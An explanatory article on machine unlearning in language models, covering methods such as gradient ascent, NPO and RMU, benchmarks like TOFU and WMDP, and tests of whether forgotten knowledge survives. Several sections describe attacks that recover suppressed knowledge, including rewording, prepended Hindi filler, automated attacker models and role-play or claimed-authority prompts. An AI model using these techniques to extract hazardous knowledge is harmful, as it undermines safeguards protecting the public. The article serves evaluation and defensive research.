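# Output-based and weight-based tests of whether a language model has forgotten

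## Removing knowledge from a model and hiding it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a language model, that knowledge might be a private person's date of birth, the text of a novel, or a laboratory technique that would help someone make a weapon. Success is hard to judge because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it.

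### How facts get into the weights

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine the prediction. An algorithm sets these numbers during training. It takes a passage of text, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make those tokens slightly more probable. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Once the training text has given the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO) often enough, the weights reach values that make the model produce "1948" when a prompt asks for it.

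At each layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A final output layer turns the last of these vectors into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) point out in *Forget What Comes Next* that a model can therefore reproduce a memorised passage only if its hidden states carry information about the tokens that follow. The model stores a fact in how its weights act on a prompt, and the same weights act on many other prompts, so the fact has no separate entry that could be deleted.

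Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors for *TOFU*, so that no model could already know about them. They then fine-tuned existing models on questions and answers about these authors (fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen body of text). Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B's answers scored 0.36 on ROUGE, which measures overlap with the correct wording on a scale from 0 to 1. After five passes through the data, they scored 0.98. Because the authors were invented, the initial 0.36 reflects shared phrasing and lucky guesses, which means a model can score above zero on a fact it doesn't know.

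### Why developers want some of it out

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give three motives for unlearning. Models can recite personal details such as social security numbers, while the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Californian law give people a right to demand deletion of their data. Models can also reproduce copyrighted books, and they might help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, base their case for unlearning on this weakness, arguing that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model lacks.

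An exact method is to remove the unwanted documents from the training data and train a new model on the rest. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 180 papers, describes this as generally infeasible for large models because of the scale of the data, and outside auditors cannot do it at all when the data are proprietary. Deletion requests also keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. European law allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot handle both with one retraining.

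A partial remedy called SISA splits the training data into portions and saves copies of the model during training. Retraining can then start from a copy that was not trained on the data in question. This guarantees that the data's influence is removed, but only if developers set up SISA before training. Qiu and colleagues note that researchers mostly apply such schemes to fine-tuning, where the datasets are small.

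### The main methods

Most methods instead train the finished model a little further, with an objective meant to remove the influence of one body of text, the forget set, while preserving the influence of another, the retain set. The result is called the unlearned model.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The quantity to minimise is then

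$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Gradient ascent is meant to roughly reverse the gradient descent used in training. But it pushes down the logarithm of the answer's probability, which has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues show in a small classifier that the gradient stays the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the answer, so the weights keep moving. On TOFU, they found that the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish.

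Gradient difference adds a counterweight, the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the retained text counts. This helps, though damage still spreads. When Maini and colleagues applied it to a Llama model, answers about the invented authors in the retain set deteriorated sharply along with those in the forget set. Answers about real authors suffered less, and general world facts hardly at all.

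Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, puts a floor under gradient ascent. It compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Once an answer has become far less likely than it used to be, the fraction $r$ is close to zero and the logarithm is close to log 1, or zero, so making the answer even less likely barely reduces the loss. Each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent, and that the two methods coincide as the constant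 $\beta$ goes to zero.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the hidden states. Li and colleagues choose one layer and draw a random direction $u$, which stays fixed. They then train the model so that every token of hazardous text produces, at that layer, a hidden state near $c\,u$, where $c$ sets the length. With $h_\theta(t)$ for the hidden state of token $t$ and $h_{\text{orig}}(t)$ for its value in the original model, the loss is

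$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert^2 .$$

The second term keeps the hidden states of harmless text close to their original values. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the first term with a TOFU author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If all the forget-set tokens are mapped to the same vector, later layers receive the same input for both parents, and the model has to give the same answer when asked about either parent's job.

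Li and colleagues used RMU to bring scores on hazardous questions close to chance. They also observe that, because the method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The same doubt applies to gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. Those methods penalise an output, and RMU penalises a hidden state at one depth, but none of their losses measures what the weights still contain. Blocking the route from a stored fact to the answer may therefore lower the loss as well as erasing the fact would.

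### Removal and suppression

A fact has been removed from a model when the weights no longer carry information about it. If the weights still carry that information but the model does not express it, the fact has been suppressed.

A formal version of removal comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, who ask the reader to consider whether the WHO dates from 1948 or 1949. The true year is 1948. Imagine a second history in which it was 1949 and every document agreed. Train a model in each history and apply the same unlearning method to both. If the method removes the fact, the two sets of weights should not differ in any predictable way. They may differ by chance, since training involves randomness, but nobody holding one of the models could work out which history it came from. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after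 training and $U$ the unlearning method. Then $U$ fully removes the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two equally likely years, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit.

A model that doesn't know a fact should answer a two-choice question about it correctly about half the time. Suppose unlearning instead makes a model always pick the false year over the true one. Under this definition, its weights still hold the full bit of information, even though its 0% accuracy could be mistaken for perfect forgetting, because anyone who knows about the treatment can recover the true year by choosing the other answer. A method that lowers the probability of the truth, as gradient ascent does, can leave this kind of trace.

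Nobody can compute the mutual information directly for a real model, because it depends on many possible training runs in two histories, and a developer has only one run in one history. Deeb and Roger use attacks instead. If a procedure can extract the answers from the unlearned weights without supplying them, the weights still contained the information. When there are two equally likely answers and a procedure is right 90% of the time, the mutual information is at least 0.53 bits. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, since a better procedure might have succeeded, so Deeb and Roger conclude from chance accuracy only that the mutual information is "probably low". The same limitation applies to their own procedure, which retrains the model on some forgotten facts and tests it on others.

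They also restrict the definition to facts that nobody could guess. Anyone who roughly knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method could be expected to remove that ability. But general knowledge doesn't help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949.

Much of the field uses another standard, the never-taught reference, which is a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. It is also called the retain, retrained, gold or oracle model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning as exact if the unlearned weights follow the same probability distribution as the weights of models trained on the retain set alone. This is rarely possible for large models, so approximate unlearning requires only that some distance between the two distributions, measured in weights or in behaviour, stay below a tolerance. A model can miss this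 target in either direction. Lee and colleagues call it under-unlearning when the loss on the forgotten text stays too low, and over-unlearning when it rises above the loss on comparable text that the model never saw. Either gap can reveal that the text was once in the training data.

An exact match with the reference implies zero mutual information if nothing in the retain set hints at the answer, because the reference's weights cannot depend on a fact that was never in its data. The converse is false, because a network reset to random numbers carries no information about the WHO but does not resemble any reference.

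The criteria diverge more seriously when the fact also appears outside the forget set. If a web page that gives the year 1948 is deleted, a model trained without that page will still learn the year elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues hold that a correctly unlearned model should then be able to give the year too. That model would fail Deeb and Roger's criterion. The right verdict depends on the reason for the deletion. Someone who withdraws a document has no claim over the same facts in other documents, but a developer worried about a pathogen gains little if the model learned the protocol from a different paper.

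The criteria can also give different results for skills. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission. After unlearning, the model might fail on the original problems but still be better at mathematics than if it had never seen the traces. Comparing it with a model that was never trained on them can reveal the difference. Deeb and Roger concede that their test does not extend to such cases, because it requires facts that are independent of each other, and a capability like coding can't be divided into such facts.

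### What people mean by "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues would restrict the term "machine unlearning" to making a model approximately match a reference model that was never taught a precisely specified forget set. They sort other work called unlearning into five categories: lowering the likelihood of certain outputs, scrambling internal representations, editing facts, training refusals, and filtering a model's inputs or outputs without changing its weights. Gradient ascent and NPO fall under the first category and RMU under the second, so none of the main methods counts as unlearning in this strict sense.

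Their complaint is about evidence more than vocabulary. A paper can claim to contribute to data deletion and then count a near-zero score on questions about the forget set as success. A model that refuses every question would also score near zero. A model that was never taught the forget set would often score higher, because it makes sensible guesses and its answers share phrasing with the correct ones (as the 0.36 on TOFU illustrates). Below a certain point, then, a lower score means a worse match to the never-taught model.

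This classification is a little unfair to NPO, because Zhang and colleagues name the retrained model as their target and measure their distance from it, though they have no guarantee of reaching it. Yoon and colleagues also respond to several objections to their proposal. They grant that many deployments only need the model to withhold information, and that non-disclosure is then a sufficient goal if it is called that. Where retraining isn't feasible, they ask authors to state the best substitute reference they have. They even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that each qualified use comes with a stated guarantee and a baseline.

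Hazardous knowledge does not fit any of the five headings well. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs more than a model that doesn't output the knowledge. The developer also lacks a precise forget set for comparing the model with a reference, because the knowledge is scattered through the pretraining data. Removal in Deeb and Roger's sense comes closer to what the developer needs than any of the five headings, but it may be stricter than necessary. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety might only require making the information hard enough to reach. They prefer the stricter target because researchers tend to overestimate how hard the information is to reach.

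### Benchmarks and kinds of test

Three datasets recur throughout this literature, and they differ in whether a never-taught reference exists.

TOFU has 20 questions on each of 200 invented authors, and the task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. The model learned about the authors through fine-tuning, so the reference model takes little compute to make. It is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

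MUSE uses real text from the Harry Potter books and from BBC news articles published after August 2023. It scores each method on six criteria, including verbatim recall, factual recall and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. It also includes a retrained model for comparison.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has no such reference. As published, *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a later unlearning method, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge closely related to dangerous material but leave out the most dangerous parts, and models can answer many of them from pretraining alone. Yoon and colleagues therefore class WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. Deeb and Roger also caution that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning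 look more robust than it is for facts from pretraining.

The tests that can be run with any of these datasets depend on the tester's access to the model. Output tests need only the model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and many of them work through a public interface. Weight-based tests need the weights and fall into two families. In the first, the tester reads the hidden states or inspects the parameters. In the second, which also requires training data and computing time, the tester trains the unlearned model further and measures how much of the lost performance returns. Ideally, the tester also gives the same training to a reference model that was never taught the material, to see how much of the gain is fresh learning.

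The families of tests correspond roughly to what different people could do with a model. Deeb and Roger match direct questioning to ordinary use, where the information might come out unintentionally, and retraining to an attacker trying to recover it. If a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can run every test an auditor can. Keeping the weights private limits attackers to fewer tests, but they can still retrain the model if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

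## Tests that question the model

Output tests use only a model's answers or its answer probabilities. They take little compute, and most papers that propose an unlearning method rely on them.

### The standard scores

Multiple choice is the simplest case. A WMDP question has four options, labelled A to D. The tester shows the model the question and options, looks up the logit of each letter (the raw score a token gets before the model converts scores into probabilities) and takes the letter with the highest logit as the model's choice. Some testers instead let the model write an answer and look for a letter in it. A model that guesses gets 25% right on average. The standard error of that score is 1.2 percentage points over WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and 4.3 points over a sample of 100, so a score of 30% on the sample could easily be luck.

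Free-form answers are scored by how much they overlap with the correct answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Maini and colleagues use the recall version, which divides the length of that sequence by the length of the correct answer. This score depends on phrasing as much as content. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, asked an unlearned model about the TOFU author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. It replied that the father was an architect and the mother a journalist. Both jobs are wrong, but the reply contains 11 of the correct answer's 14 words in order, so its recall is 0.79. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, report a correct answer that scored low. After NPO, a model that should have forgotten which language another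 author writes in answered "She mainly writes in English," which scored 0.20.

Answer probability avoids generating text at all. The tester supplies the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ and computes

$$P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long answer doesn't score low merely for being long. Maini and colleagues include it because unlearning can change the model's top-ranked reply while leaving the old answer as probable as before. Its weakness is that fine-tuning inflates the probability of one exact wording, and a drop may mean only that the model has lost the wording.

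TOFU's truth ratio is meant to get round this. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of each correct answer and five false answers $\hat a_i$ on the same template. For an author of historical fiction, one false answer has the same sentence with "Romance" in place of the genre. The truth ratio is the average probability of the false answers divided by the probability of the paraphrase:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

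In an invented example, a model gives the paraphrase 0.60 and the false answers 0.12 on average. $R$ is then 0.2, and the model clearly favours the truth. If unlearning lowers the paraphrase to 0.15 and leaves the false answers unchanged, $R$ rises to 0.8. A model that was never taught the fact may not have an $R$ of exactly 1, since some falsehoods sound more likely than the truth. Maini and colleagues therefore use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a never-taught reference model. They call the test's p-value forget quality.

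### What forget quality can and cannot establish

The table gives invented truth ratios for a forget set of five questions.

| Question | Unlearned model | Never-taught reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of values in each column that are at or below a threshold. The largest difference between the two shares, across all thresholds, is $D$. At a threshold of 0.7, the shares are three of the five unlearned values and one of the five reference values, a difference of 0.4. No other threshold gives a larger difference, so $D$ is 0.4. If both columns came from the same distribution, a difference of at least 0.4 would arise by chance 87% of the time, so forget quality is 0.87.

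On every question, the unlearned model leans further towards the truth than the reference does, even though the test result suggests excellent forgetting. The test misses this because it compares the two columns without matching them question by question, and because five questions are too few to reveal a consistent but moderate difference. A high p-value means only that the data fail to rule out that the models are the same.

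The number of questions matters enormously. For $n$ questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, gives the approximation

$$\text{forget quality} \approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}.$$

TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions and its largest has 400. With 40 questions, a difference of 0.3 between the two distributions gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for calling them different. With 400 questions, the same difference gives about $5\times10^{-16}$. Forget quality is therefore a lenient test on the small set, yet none of the four baselines that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 scored above 0.05 on it.

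The score also depends on which answers the tester prepared. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a Llama model on the smallest forget set. Forget quality rose from $10^{-20.7}$ to $10^{-5.0}$, while the model still recited the original answers word for word. Forget quality is a p-value, and $10^{-5}$ is still a clear failure at the 0.05 threshold, but papers often plot the logarithm and treat a rise as progress. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones, the score collapsed.

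They propose to drop prepared answers altogether. Their measure, FADE, draws 100 answers per question from each model and asks how probable the other model finds them:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{unl}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{unl}}$ are the answer distributions of the reference and the unlearned model for a given question. A value of zero means they agree. On TOFU, many unlearned models ended up further from the reference than they had been before unlearning, even as their forget quality improved. This measure tests resemblance to the reference better than forget quality does, but it can't be used for WMDP, which has no reference model. It also covers only the questions the tester asks.

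### Broken answers that count as forgotten

Gradient ascent can move a model away from its reference by breaking the model. Li, Wang and colleagues show a model that answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always" until it ran out of space. Its answer probability, ROUGE-L and truth-ratio score (inverted so that low means forgotten) were all 0.00, the best possible scores for forgetting. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, because a model that can no longer read the question scores 25%, the same as one that understands the question but doesn't know the answer.

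TOFU's safeguard is a separate score called model utility. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which are the probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio scores on three other sets of questions (the retained invented authors, real authors and general facts). One very low score lowers a harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

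The utility score excludes the forget set, however, so a model can produce nonsense only about the forgotten authors without lowering its score. RMU has this effect. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an RMU model answered a plain question about a forgotten author with a long string of capital letters. A model never taught about that author would have made a fluent guess. The nonsense shows that the model treats this author differently, but not whether the fact is still in the weights.

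Unlearning can also damage knowledge that neither the forget set nor the utility questions cover. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless expert questions in each of two fields, close in subject to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Llama-3-8B answered all the biology questions correctly before RMU and 26% after it, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 60% to 40%. The drop on the cybersecurity questions, the only ones a human expert checked, was about as steep. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for such gaps and found that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to up to 98.7% of the test cases, though the original model could answer them. Low accuracy on the forget set is therefore hard to interpret without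 also testing harmless questions on closely related subjects.

### Rewording the question

If an unlearning method has only taught the model to fail on a particular kind of prompt, a different prompt may still draw out the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods this way with rephrased WMDP questions. They suggested that unlearning might mostly change the model's output and leave the knowledge in place.

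Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, extended the idea to eight methods and three families of models. They rewrote WMDP's biology questions as conversations and poems, removed technical terms, translated the questions into about ten languages, and put irrelevant text in front of them. For each version they recorded the answer letter the model wrote and the letter with the highest logit. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct option from the hidden states.

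Placing a meaningless paragraph of Hindi before the question reversed most of the effect of one unlearning method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). ELM had lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%, and the added paragraph raised it to 57.3%. The paragraph contained nothing about biology, so it can't have taught the model the answers, and the probes became more accurate along with the answers. ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3 also recovered, to between 47% and 59%. Translating the questions themselves into Hindi didn't raise the ELM model's score, which stayed near 29%.

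The other seven methods resisted these tests. RMU stayed near 30% under every rewording, and the probes found no usable information in its hidden states. PB&J and representation rerouting also kept most of the model's general ability. The remaining four methods were TAR (which trains a model to resist later tampering), gradient difference, RepNoise and a variant of RMU with adversarial training. Models trained with these four scored lower than the originals on tinyMMLU, a set of 100 general questions, and Jang and colleagues suspect that these models are robust partly because they are worse at everything. With only 100 questions, moderate losses from the other methods could also have gone unnoticed.

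The models' logits mostly agreed with their written answers. Jang and colleagues therefore concluded that refusals and badly formatted answers were not masking knowledge the models still had. RMU's results, however, did depend on the answer format.

A tester can also ask about related facts instead of the fact itself. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model whose answers no longer include the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If its answers still include the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer that it is a volcano.

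Their test automates this. It writes the forgotten fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and uses Wikidata, a public database of facts, to list things connected to the subject. It asks the unlearned model whether each candidate fact is true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options, and corrects the resulting probabilities for over- or underconfidence. A fact stays in if the model chooses "Yes" and the entropy of its answer,

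$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

is at most 1 bit, the value for an even split between "Yes" and one other option. The search then repeats from each new object, up to a fixed number of steps. A stronger language model finally judges how well the surviving facts support the forgotten one, with human experts checking a sample of its verdicts. Wei and colleagues found that the usual tests overestimate forgetting, and that even facts the model held with low confidence helped the judge.

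A model trained on text about the crater but not the volcano would support the same inference. It would fail the test even though it matched the never-taught reference perfectly. Whether that failure matters depends on the reason for the deletion, as it does with facts that also appear outside the forget set.

### Prompts written by another model

Tests that rely on hand-written rewordings use a few dozen at most. REBEL, a method by Rybak and colleagues, automates the search for rewordings that draw out the true answer. An attacker model writes variants of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it reveals. The attacker model then uses the best variants to write the next round. The search stops at the first clear success or after five rounds, by which time it may have tried 4,220 prompts for one question.

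On TOFU's largest forget set, a model trained with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, gave the answer to 2% of plain questions. This rose to 45% when each question was asked up to 1,000 times with random sampling, and to 60% with REBEL. For RMU, the figures were 0.25%, 1.75% and 16.5%. Gradient difference was the most resistant, at 8.25% with REBEL. On 100 biology questions from WMDP, accuracy across six methods ranged from 21% to 32% with plain questions and from 31% to 93% with REBEL.

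The WMDP figures are less alarming than they look. REBEL counts a question as recovered if at least one variant makes the correct letter rank highest, and the attacker model has access to the correct letter. A model that picked one of the four letters at random for each new wording would "recover" $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%, of the answers after ten wordings. Real models don't guess afresh each time, but some of REBEL's gains could arise this way. Rybak and colleagues didn't test a model that had never been taught the material, which would have helped show how many. Some rewritten questions also changed their meaning. For example, a question about whether a laboratory method could be used on a class of substances became one about whether it would always work.

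The TOFU results are harder to attribute to luck, because few people would guess a free-text answer correctly. But the attacker model is given the true answer and sometimes reveals it, despite instructions not to. For example, when the hidden fact was that an author grew up in Karachi, the published variants mention Karachi. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated attack from their benchmark because its prompts kept revealing clues.

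The most widely publicised study of this kind is by Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. It dates from August 2026, and Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented it to a general audience on 30 November. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these leave the weights unchanged and add either trained vectors or worked examples with a wrong answer to the prompt. These two methods had a forget quality below 0.01 on the largest forget set, so the team attacked only the other four, using the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors.

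A second Llama model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role play, claimed authority and hypothetical framing, and revised those that failed. A judge model scored the replies, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the average success rate across the eight styles and the forget quality on the same 40 questions. AltPO resembles NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers.

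| Method | Forget quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

With 40 questions, $D$ can change only in steps of one fortieth. Both methods had a largest difference of five questions, so both values are 0.919.

Elaborate prompting explains little of the success. The "direct" style, which asks for the full factual answer to the original question, worked 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Multiple choice was the least effective style, at 45% to 70%. Gupta and colleagues give no success rate for the bare questions under the same judge, so how much the attacks added is unknown.

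They also did not attack a model that was never taught about the two authors, although computing forget quality requires one. This matters more than any other detail of the design. If that model scored 70% with the same prompts and judge, NPO's 72.8% would mean that only about a sixth of the detectable knowledge was left. If it scored 10%, about four fifths would be left.

There are reasons to expect a fairly high figure. The judge gave the reply about the architect and the journalist a score of 0.739, far above the threshold. One of the team checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. In the study's showcase example, a SimNPO model reveals that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which his surname strongly suggests. REBEL's judge was much stricter and did not count replies that scored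 around 0.8.

Some of the leaks are certainly real. An NPO model reproduced a full sentence about how one author's parents had shaped his style, and an AltPO model named the French literary prize that the other author had won. Correlations between methods were weak, from −0.02 to 0.29, whereas the same questions should leak after every method if most successes were easy guesses. The study therefore shows that a model can have a forget quality close to 1 and still recite answers it was meant to forget, but it does not establish how much knowledge survived.

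Its finding that little leaks outside English has even less support. The team translated the 40 questions into seven languages and counted a leak when ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3. They found leaks in 33 of 1,116 cases (2.95%). The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But the team gives no figure for the model before unlearning, which was trained on these authors only in English and may never have answered well in Arabic. ROUGE-L also counts shared words, and a correct reply in Arabic script shares almost no words with an English answer. The paper describes a back-translation check for the questions but none for the replies.

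Diamant and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison between methods. On WMDP's biology questions, Llama-3-8B scored 25.0% after RMU and 26.1% after SimNPO, down from 69.1% before unlearning. They then ran several attacks, including one that uses the weights to optimise the prompt, and kept the highest accuracy for each method. RMU's score rose to 28.1% and SimNPO's to 60.1%. Taking the best of several noisy scores raises the result slightly even for a model that is guessing, so RMU's rise may mean nothing. SimNPO's rise is too large to be noise, but some of the attacks put related questions and answers in the prompt, which might themselves have helped the model.

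RMU thus held up against prompts on WMDP in two studies, but on TOFU it leaked under REBEL and had the highest attack success of the four methods that Gupta and colleagues tested. A method's result on one benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to another. No study has run the same attack on both benchmarks while keeping everything else equal. RMU was designed for WMDP, and it also badly damaged Llama-3-8B's knowledge of neighbouring biology there. Either fact could explain the difference.

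### Why a failed search cannot show absence

A successful attack shows that the model has not forgotten, provided that the prompt did not supply the answer and a model that was never taught the answer could not have guessed it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model has forgotten. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and REBEL tries at most 4,220. If those were a random sample, 4,220 failures would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.07% of prompts work, which could still be nearly $10^{87}$ prompts. The sample isn't random, however, since one attacker model generates all the prompts.

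A model's apparent robustness can depend on whether the test includes one particular alteration of the questions. Jang and colleagues list results for 17 alterations on Zephyr-7B. The Hindi filler brought ELM to 57%, while the best of the other 16 brought it to about 40% and most left it near 30%. Without the Hindi filler, ELM would have looked fairly robust. Rybak and colleagues found something similar when they ran REBEL with three different search schedules against the same SimNPO model. The schedules recovered between 42% and 51% of the answers, and they did not all recover the same ones. On Zephyr-7B with SimNPO, even the best attack that Diamant and colleagues tried scored lower (41.4%) than the plain questions (45.6%).

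Rybak and colleagues argue that if a model has truly forgotten something, no prompt should reliably bring it back. That is right, but the absence of such a prompt does not prove that the model has forgotten. Even an exhaustive search would only test what the model does with its present weights. If unlearning has stopped a stored fact from affecting the output for every prompt, no question will reveal the fact, but a small change to the weights might.

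## Tests that read the hidden states

Someone who has a model's weights can record the hidden states it computes while answering and check whether they carry a fact that the answer leaves out. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, explain how this can happen. The final output layer multiplies the last hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get one logit per token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If moving $h$ along some direction $v$ raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same however far $h$ moves. The position of $h$ along $v$ can therefore encode a fact without affecting the answer.

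They build a theorem on this. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how unevenly the direction $v$ affects the logits. The information about the fact that reaches the output is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, while the information in the hidden state has a lower bound that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes random noise in the hidden state that is independent of the prompt. A real model has no such noise, because the prompt and the weights determine the hidden state. The argument from softmax doesn't need that assumption, but it shows only that a model can hide a fact in this way. Measurements are needed to find out whether unlearned models do.

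### Training a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a fact from a hidden state $h$ by computing

$$\hat p = \sigma(w\cdot h + c),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $c$ and leaves the language model alone.

*LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing knowledge from training data to answers, describes a typical procedure. The tester pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, runs the model on both texts, and saves the hidden state of the last token at every layer. The tester then trains a separate probe for each layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and compares the layers on a separate set of questions using AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher $\hat p$ than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the best layer's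 probe is used on the test questions. If the layer were chosen on the test questions themselves, the best of 32 layers would look good partly by luck.

The probe must also be tested on questions that were not in its training data. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples perfectly, including a random one.

A probe needs to be tested on people who never appeared in its training data, not just on new questions about the same people. Suppose a tester trains a probe to predict a TOFU author's genre from ten of the 20 questions about him and tests it on the other ten. All 20 prompts contain the author's name, so the hidden states identify him even if the model contains no other information about him. The probe can then learn from its own training data that this name goes with historical fiction, which it cannot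 do for authors missing from that data.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule to models trained on an artificial grammar. It trains probes only on sequences built with rules that the fine-tuning kept, and tests them on sequences containing rules that the fine-tuning deleted. A high score means that the model still represents the deleted rules, and in the same way as the kept ones. Because the test is so strict, a probe can also fail when the model has kept the information in a different form.

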